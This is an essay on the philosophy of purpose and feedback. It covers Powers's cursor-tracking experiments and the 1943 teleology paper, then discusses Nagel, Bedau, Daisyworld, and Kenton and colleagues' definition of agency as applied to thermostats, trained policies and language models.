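The subject could sense *d* only through its effect on the cursor. Powers used a random sequence that would not repeat for 37,000 hours because a critic had suggested that subjects were memorising the regular waves he used at first.

For the basic experiment, he asked the subject to hold the cursor level with a row of dots in the middle of the screen. Each run began without a disturbance, so that he could measure where the subject was actually keeping the cursor, and then continued for about a minute with the disturbance on. The cursor typically strayed from that position by about 2 per cent of the full scale. To hold *c* at zero, the handle must be at −*d*, and the handle's trace was close to a mirror image of the disturbance.

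From the data Powers estimated a loop gain of at least 30, with a negative sign because the correction opposes the disturbance. The share of a steady disturbance that gets through is then

1 / (1 + 30) ≈ 0.03

or about 3 per cent. (A loop can have so high a gain for slow changes and remain stable, provided that its gain is below one for swings so fast that the corrections arrive reversed.)

In this experiment the instructions gave the goal away. Powers therefore put four cursors side by side, each with its own disturbance. The same handle moved all of them, but it moved the second and fourth in the opposite direction to the first and third:

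*c*₁ = *h* + *d*₁

*c*₂ = −*h* + *d*₂

*c*₃ = *h* + *d*₃

*c*₄ = −*h* + *d*₄

The subject chose one cursor and held it still. Every movement of the handle affected all four cursors, so nobody could have identified the chosen one by watching the subject's hand.

Suppose the subject picks the second cursor and each disturbance typically moves its cursor 10 units. To cancel *d*₂, the handle must also move about 10 units. The handle moves without regard to the disturbances on cursors one, three and four, so each of them has a variance (the average squared distance from its mean position) of about 10² + 10² = 200, and typically strays about 14 units. If the second cursor strays by only 2 units, its variance is 4, one-fiftieth of what it would be if the handle moved without regard to *d*₂.

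Powers summarised this comparison as a stability factor, which is zero for a quantity that varies as much as expected and negative for one that the subject's actions stabilise. It was typically between −4 and −9 for the cursor a subject was controlling. For the other cursors, it ranged from −1 to +1 in short runs and came close to 0 in runs of ten minutes. When he covered the controlled cursor with a strip of cardboard, it began to wander like the others. Covering any of the other cursors made no difference.

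Then he asked subjects to hold some other aspect of the display constant, without telling them which. Most were baffled at first, and some remained so until he gave them broad hints. One solution is to keep the first and fourth cursors level with each other. The gap between them is

*c*₁ − *c*₄ = 2*h* + *d*₁ − *d*₄

which the handle can hold at zero. It could do nothing about the gap between the first and the third, because there *h* cancels out. Subjects could also keep three cursors in a straight line or at a fixed angle. Powers counted 16 such possibilities, of which a subject could control only one at a time.

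An observer who tested only single cursors would miss the goal here. In the example with 10-unit disturbances, a subject who keeps the first and fourth cursors level lets each of them wander by about 7 units, when the observer would expect 12. The difference hints that the subject is controlling something, but neither cursor is close to being under control. The observer finds the goal only after considering the gap between the two cursors as a possible variable.

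### The misread diagram

In these experiments, the correlation between the positions of a controlled cursor and the handle was usually below 0.1. (A correlation of 1 or −1 means that two quantities have an exact linear relation, and 0 that they have none.) The correlation between the handle and the disturbance was usually above 0.99 in absolute value. A psychologist looking for the stimulus behind the response would therefore dismiss the cursor and choose the disturbance, which the subject couldn't see.

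Powers blamed this kind of mistake partly on a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics*. In it, an arrow labelled "input" meets the feedback at a device that subtracts one from the other. Psychologists took the input to be a stimulus from the senses. According to Powers, the input is the reference value, and sensory signals belong on the feedback path. Engineers draw the reference value as an input because somebody outside the machine sets it, as a driver does with a cruise control. Powers thought that in an organism, internal processes set the reference value, and that "purpose" is another name for it.

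Powers noticed the same mistake in tracking experiments on pilots and gunners. The experimenter called the distance between cursor and target "error", but it is an error for the subject only if they want it to be zero. When Powers asked people to hold the cursor at "some other position", they did so just as accurately. In the usual experiment nobody notices this, because the experimenter explains the task and the subject complies.

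This criticism fits the psychologists who borrowed the diagram better than it fits the cyberneticians as a group. McCulloch and Pitts had already distinguished between devices that keep an internal quantity constant and devices whose reference value can be changed from outside. But the criticism does apply to the method of "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), because if the observer picks the wrong final state, the error measured from it exists only in the observer's description and not in the system.

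Powers gives the example of a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head. When a bug moves across its view, the bird turns its head to follow, and the angle of the head matches the angle of the bug almost perfectly. Because of the geometry of sight, any system that keeps the bug's image in the same place on the retina must turn by that angle. The match is therefore good evidence that the bird is controlling the position of the image, but an observer can learn almost nothing from it about how the brain does this, and can't infer that the nervous system has a very precise rule for converting one angle into the other.

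### What the test leaves open

The test compares only the quantities that the observer has thought of, and it can tell two of them apart only if a disturbance moves one more than the other. It also works only while the system is pursuing the goal. A sleeping cat doesn't resist when someone blocks the mousehole, though it may be waiting there again by evening. If the heater in the example had a second circuit that shut it off when smoke filled the room, an observer could test it for years without smoke and record only its control of temperature.

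The test can also miss a goal that a system is failing to achieve, because it detects only what the system succeeds in controlling. Tugby discusses the philosopher Douglas Ehring's example of a bird of prey that wants to kill but systematically misses and only wounds its prey. Nothing the bird does protects the outcome it wants from disturbance, so the test gives no sign that killing is its goal. When a patient with purpose tremor tries to steady the glass, his corrections make it swing more than it would if he held his arm still. An observer who relied on the stability factor would conclude that he was not controlling the glass, even though he was trying to.

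An observer also cannot tell from the test who set the reference value. Some of Powers's subjects held the cursor in the centre because he had asked them to, but a subject who had decided to keep it there would have produced the same record. Finding out requires a different experiment, in which someone tries to change the value. Pressing the "accelerate" button always raises a cruise control's target, whereas a driver who sees a new speed limit may obey it, ignore it or, as *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* suggests, do the opposite to annoy a passenger.

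### Disturbing the outcome or changing what actions do

Powers disturbs a quantity and leaves the system able to correct it in the usual way. Kenton and colleagues instead change what the system's actions do, and let it learn about the change.

The two methods can give opposite results. A thermostat passes Powers's test, but it isn't an agent by Kenton's definition, because one wired to a cooler would never learn to stop chilling the room. The mouse on the icy floor is an agent by that definition, but it fails Powers's test. It makes one choice per trial and can't correct it, so an experimenter who moves the cheese after the mouse has chosen will see no resistance.

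In one experiment, Powers changed the consequences of his subjects' actions by making the handle one-third as effective in the middle of its range as at the ends. Most subjects noticed nothing and tracked as accurately as before. In a more extreme version, the handle worked backwards near the middle, so the usual correction made the error worse. A few subjects complained that it was broken, but they performed as well as the others by moving the handle quickly across the reversed part to where it worked normally.

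This looks like the adaptation that Kenton and colleagues require, but Powers's computer simulation of a simple control system behaved the same way without having to learn anything. In the reversed region, each correction increases the error, which produces a larger correction, until the handle leaves the region. To find out whether a subject can learn, an experimenter would have to reverse the handle over its whole range and leave it reversed. A subject with a fixed rule would drive the cursor to the edge of the screen and keep it there, while one who could learn would eventually start pushing the other way.

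## Is feedback necessary or sufficient for purpose?

Powers's subjects saw at once what each movement did to the cursor and could correct their movements. A frog striking at a fly can't do this. Rosenblueth and colleagues argued that the strike is too fast for a nerve impulse to get from the retina to the brain and on to the muscles in time to change it. They said the same of a snake striking at a frog and classed both strikes as purposeful behaviour without feedback.

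"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines a class of purposeful behaviour that does not use feedback, but it also claims that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Taken literally, that claim leaves the class empty.

### Signals before the act

The two statements are compatible if the signals can come before the behaviour starts. Rosenblueth and colleagues require signals from the goal "at some time", and call behaviour non-feedback if no such signal modifies it while it is under way. A frog may see a fly, correct its position as it turns to face the fly, and only then strike.

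On this reading, whether the act involves feedback depends on when the observer takes it to begin. The turn and the strike together involve feedback, but the strike alone doesn't.

The reading also fits badly with the rest of the classification. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" counts throwing a stone at a moving target, and shooting with a bow, as advanced forms of feedback behaviour. But a stone receives no signals from the target after it leaves the hand. The thrower watches, aims and lets go, much as the frog watches, aims and strikes, yet the paper classes the throw as feedback behaviour and the strike as non-feedback behaviour.

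Rosenblueth and colleagues' other example is a machine that someone sets to strike a lamp it can't sense. The lamp's light reaches only the eyes of the person who sets the machine. If that light counts as a signal from the goal, the machine's purpose depends on its user, which they refused to accept in the case of a gun. Otherwise, the machine is purposeful without any signal from its goal. So the early-signal reading works for the animals but not for the machine.

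The biologist Ernst Mayr denied that feedback was essential. According to Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Mayr thought a goal-directed process has an endpoint that stops it and follows a program, typically a genetic one, that existed before the process began. Feedback often helps the process reach its endpoint despite disturbances, but Mayr thought this only made the process more precise. On this view, a frog's strike can be goal-directed because it needs only a program and a trigger.

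Nagel objected that the knee jerk also follows an inherited program, though we wouldn't ordinarily call it goal-directed. The knee jerk is equally a problem for the feedback theory, because it uses a negative feedback circuit of the kind that McCulloch and Pitts had in mind when they discussed reflexes. When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, the tap stretches the muscle at the front of the thigh, and the reflex contracts that muscle, which opposes the stretch. If Nagel is right that the knee jerk isn't goal-directed, neither a program nor a feedback circuit is enough to make a process goal-directed.

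### A target that moves ten metres

Suppose a submarine fires two torpedoes at a small raft 1,000 metres away. One keeps to its launch course. This is open-loop action, meaning that it receives no correcting signal once it has begun. The other homes in on a noise from the raft. Both travel at 20 metres per second, so they take 50 seconds to arrive.

If the raft shifts 10 metres sideways just after launch, the straight-running torpedo misses by 10 metres. The homing torpedo has to change course by only about 0.6 degrees. But if the raft shifts when the torpedoes are 20 metres away, the homing torpedo has one second left and also misses unless it can turn 27 degrees immediately.

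| What happens | Straight-running torpedo | Homing torpedo |
|---|---|---|
| The raft stays still | Hits | Hits |
| The raft moves 10 metres just after launch | Misses by 10 metres | Hits |
| The raft moves 10 metres too late for any correction | Misses by 10 metres | Misses by 10 metres |
| The raft stays still, but a louder decoy lies 10 metres to one side | Hits | May hit the decoy |

Feedback cannot guide an act that ends before the first correction can take effect. Suppose a fly travels at 1 metre per second, a frog's strike lasts 0.05 seconds, and the frog needs 0.1 seconds to respond to what it sees. The fly can move 5 centimetres during the strike, and the frog cannot adjust in time. To catch more flies, the frog would have to strike faster, get closer or predict where the fly will go.

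A feedback system also acts only after an error has occurred. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, argues that people often think such systems hold a variable constant, but that typical feedback mechanisms do not. An ordinary thermostat, for example, lets the room cool a little before it starts the furnace. A furnace that responded to an accurate weather forecast could start earlier and might keep the room's temperature steadier without measuring it.

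*A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) describes regulation in a way that covers both furnaces. It uses variables from Sommerhoff to diagram a disturbance that acts on both a system and its regulator. Regulation succeeds if the regulator's response and the system's state together produce an outcome within the target range. The regulator may respond to the disturbance, as the forecasting furnace does, or to the error that the disturbance causes.

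Feedback is therefore necessary for reliably reaching some goals, especially ones that move unpredictably, but not for having one. A sniper who fires at a man means to hit him, even though the bullet can't change course. The straight-running torpedo has a target only because someone aimed it, whereas the frog did its own aiming. When behaviour has no feedback, an observer has to look at what happened before the act to know whose purpose it is.

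### Does a marble in a bowl have feedback?

A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push. If this is feedback, either the marble has a purpose or feedback isn't sufficient for purpose.

Let *x* be the marble's distance from the lowest point. For small pushes, its motion follows

*m* × acceleration = −*kx* − *c* × velocity

where *m* is the marble's inertia, *k* depends on its weight and the curve of the bowl, and *c* stands for friction. Now put a small cart on a level track. A sensor measures the cart's distance *x* from a chalk mark, and a motor pushes the cart toward the mark with a force of *kx*. With friction included, the cart obeys the same equation. If the constants are equal and someone pushes both objects 3 centimetres to one side, they return in exactly the same way.

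An engineer would say that the cart works by negative feedback. Most people would intuitively hesitate to say this of the marble, even though its displacement also produces a force that reduces the displacement, and the equation doesn't distinguish it from the cart. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, complained that the concept had entered everyday vocabulary without enough critical attention. Taylor, Scheffler and others had attacked the cyberneticians for treating systems as black boxes and for using the word "teleological", but Wimsatt observed that both sides accepted the concept of feedback on largely intuitive grounds.

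An observer who only pushes the two objects will find no difference between them. But if someone tampers with the cart's sensor so that it reads 3 centimetres too far to the left, the cart will move 3 centimetres to the right of the chalk mark and stay there. Nobody can do this to the marble, because nothing in the bowl carries a signal about its position. Tilting the bowl would move the marble's resting place, but only by directly changing the forces on the marble.

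The same test distinguishes a windmill's fantail from a weathervane. If someone aims a large electric fan at the fantail, the gears turn the sails away from the real wind. A weathervane in front of the fan points into the wind blowing on it.

If feedback requires a signal that can be false, the marble doesn't have it. This fits the 1943 paper, which describes negative feedback in terms of signals from the goal. But the philosophers who later developed the theory mostly defined goal-directed systems by their response to disturbance, so they needed another way to exclude the marble.

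### Nagel's and Sommerhoff's conditions

Nagel's definition, which Tugby sets out in *Teleology* (2024), begins with a system in some state *G* and the parts whose condition affects whether it stays there. A "primary variation" is a change in one part that would by itself take the system out of *G*. The system is directively organised toward *G* if, when such a change occurs, other parts change in a way that keeps it in *G* or brings it back. A system is more strongly organised toward *G* if it can compensate for a wider range of changes.

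His main example was the water in human blood, which makes up about 90 per cent of it. Suppose someone has 5 litres of blood, of which 4.5 are water, and absorbs another half litre of water that all stays in the blood. The share of water rises to 5/5.5, or about 91 per cent. The kidneys then remove water faster until the share falls again. When the share drops too low, the muscles release water into the blood.

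Nagel knew that a marble in a bowl also returns to one state from many starting points. To exclude the marble, he adopted a further condition from Sommerhoff, who wanted a single account of goal-directedness for people, organisms without intentions, and machines. The condition, which Nagel called orthogonality, requires the relevant variables to be independent, so that at any moment each could have any value, within certain limits, regardless of the others' values. Okasha finds the requirement somewhat obscure, but explains that it was meant to exclude processes that simply follow from physical law.

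The condition is meant to distinguish a torpedo from a marble in a bowl. If a ship lies 10 degrees to the torpedo's left, the laws of physics allow the rudder to be at any angle, and the torpedo's circuits turn it left. If the marble is 3 centimetres up the side of the bowl, gravity and the slope allow only one restoring force.

The main objection is that the condition also excludes the torpedo. Once its circuits are working, the ship's direction determines the rudder's angle. If the angle didn't depend on where the ship was, nothing would be steering the torpedo toward the ship.

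Nagel therefore made an exception in 1977 for dependence that the system itself brings about. His example was Watt's governor. A steam engine's speed determines the angle of the governor's arms only because of how the parts fit together, and no law of nature relates the two. If the governor is disconnected, its arms can be at any angle whatever the engine's speed.

Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, replies that the bowl also passes this test. If someone shatters the bowl, the marble no longer returns. The restoring force on the marble depends on the arrangement of the parts as well as on gravity, just as the governor's action does.

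Bedau also considers several conditions that a defender of Nagel might try:

| Proposed condition | Bedau's counterexample |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables affect the system | A pendulum on a rubber band that changes length with the temperature meets the condition |
| At least two independent forces restore the system | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet meets it |
| The restoring forces are coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail it, because each responds only to the water in the blood |
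| The causal connection between disturbance and response is indirect | A pendulum can meet it if someone adds enough machinery |

He imagines a pendulum whose rubber band is heated according to the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and concludes that complexity can't give a goal to a system that lacks one.

He is right about complexity, but the signal test doesn't depend on it. The traffic count is a signal, but falsifying it would change only the length of the band. The bob would still come to rest directly below its support, because the count doesn't measure how far to the side the bob has swung. The cart on its track is much simpler, but it has the right kind of signal.

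Another response is to accept that the marble is goal-directed, but only slightly. Nagel allowed directive organisation to come in degrees, so Tugby wonders why this isn't the better answer. Nagel feared that the concept would then apply to almost everything and become useless. But a concept can apply to everything and still be useful. Everything has a temperature, and it is useful to know which things are hot. Bedau's other objection, that a faulty system may keep returning to the wrong state, is harder to answer. If a thermostat's dial slips from 20 degrees to 30, then on this theory its goal would be 30 degrees.

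### A planet that regulates its temperature

Some systems have the right kind of signal and still don't seem to have a purpose. Alicea and colleagues discuss Daisyworld, a simulated planet that the scientist James Lovelock used in 1983. Its dark daisies absorb sunlight and warm their surroundings, while its pale daisies reflect sunlight and cool them. The pale daisies spread when the planet gets too warm, and the dark ones spread when it gets too cold, so the temperature stays fairly steady even if the sun grows considerably brighter.

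If someone warmed only Daisyworld's flower beds, the pale daisies would spread and the rest of the planet would become colder than before. Since a misleading local temperature can disrupt its regulation, Daisyworld has negative feedback even in the narrow sense. But no daisy grows in order to regulate the climate, and nothing on the planet stores a target temperature. Alicea and colleagues argue that a system can regulate well without any purpose, and that much behaviour that looks purposeful isn't. If they are right about Daisyworld, feedback isn't sufficient for purpose.

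Bedau thinks such systems aren't goal-directed because their return to equilibrium is of no value to anything. He imagines an animal whose organ of balance consists of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one, and a person who uses a marble in a bowl to measure how stable a surface is. The marble moves as it did before, but its movement now benefits the animal or the person, so Bedau says it has become part of a goal-directed system. The beneficiary must have interests of its own, as a plant does. The whirlpool in a draining bath has none, even though it needs a steady flow of water to continue.

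These examples show that benefit can give the marble a function, but they are less convincing about goals. Suppose the owner of a house dies and nobody enters it again. The thermostat keeps the rooms at 20 degrees until the fuel runs out, although nobody benefits. On Bedau's account, the thermostat seems to have lost its goal when the owner died, yet it would respond to an open window exactly as before. Bedau rejects the idea that goals depend on human interest, partly because there would then be no goal-directed systems without humans, but his own theory has a similar consequence for machines.

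### When the heater starts to cool

Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, an existing thermostat isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if its heater began to cool the room. But designers who knew about the change would probably have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent.

Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. Developers usually freeze the resulting policy after training. If the effects of its actions then change, the policy stays the same, although retraining would have produced a different one. So the training process counts as an agent, but the trained policy generally doesn't. They admit that considering a system's origin may seem inconvenient, but they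 think it is an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

Ashby's homeostat seems to pass this test without its maker's help, since it usually found new settings after he reversed a connection. No feedback guides the frog's strike itself, but frogs that struck badly left fewer offspring, so errors in earlier strikes helped to shape later ones. The 1943 claim that all purposeful behaviour requires feedback is therefore partly right, as long as the feedback can act on whatever produced the behaviour.

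A drawback of Kenton and colleagues' test is that it counts many more things as parts of agents. If a potter knew that gravity was about to reverse, they would make a bowl for holding marbles the other way up. So the potter and the bowl together adapt, just as the designers and the thermostat do. Rosenblueth and colleagues rejected the view that every machine is purposeful because somebody made it for something. Kenton and colleagues don't have to accept that view, since the agent is the potter together with the bowl, not the bowl alone, but their test doesn't show how a finished thermostat differs from a finished bowl.

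Their verdict on trained policies is less clear when a policy can adapt during a single run. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed during use, but it can change its behaviour after reading the results of its earlier actions. Suppose a model has to reach a square five steps to its right, and an experimenter has secretly swapped the commands for left and right. A policy that considers only its present position will go left until it hits a wall. A model that also keeps track of its moves may notice after one step that it is six squares away. If it then switches commands, it arrives after seven moves instead of five, with no change to its parameters.

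Whether this makes the model an agent on Kenton's definition depends on what the experimenter counts as a trial. If each move is a trial, the model qualifies, because its rule changed from "right" to "left" when the effects of the commands changed. If the whole run is one trial, the model may have followed a single rule throughout, such as trying a command and abandoning it if it makes things worse. But we could also describe a person who learns to use a faulty handle as following a single rule, and Kenton and colleagues count people as agents. It therefore seems better to call such a model an agent with respect to the changes it can detect and correct within the run.

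### The kind of purpose that feedback explains

In *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, von Glasersfeld argues that Rosenblueth and colleagues confused two kinds of purpose in their 1943 paper. They said that designers build a roulette wheel to be purposeless. Von Glasersfeld replies that the designers build it to produce random numbers and would consider it a costly failure if it didn't. He borrows a distinction from the cybernetician Gordon Pask between the purpose someone has for a thing and the purpose an observer finds when describing it. Producing random numbers is the casino's purpose for the wheel, and the wheel needs no feedback to serve that purpose.

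Even in nature, what a system corrects for may differ from what the correction is good for. Some freshwater plankton move up and down each day. The philosopher Larry Wright wrote in 1973 that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, as experiments with artificial light can show, while the function of the movement is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks the function is more likely to be something like avoiding predators, but he accepts that the plankton respond mainly to light.

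Feedback captures purpose in the first of Wright's senses. A system has this kind of purpose if a signal about its distance from some state controls its actions so that they reduce that distance. For the plankton, that state is a certain level of light. An experimenter could use a lamp to lead them to their predators while their feedback worked perfectly.
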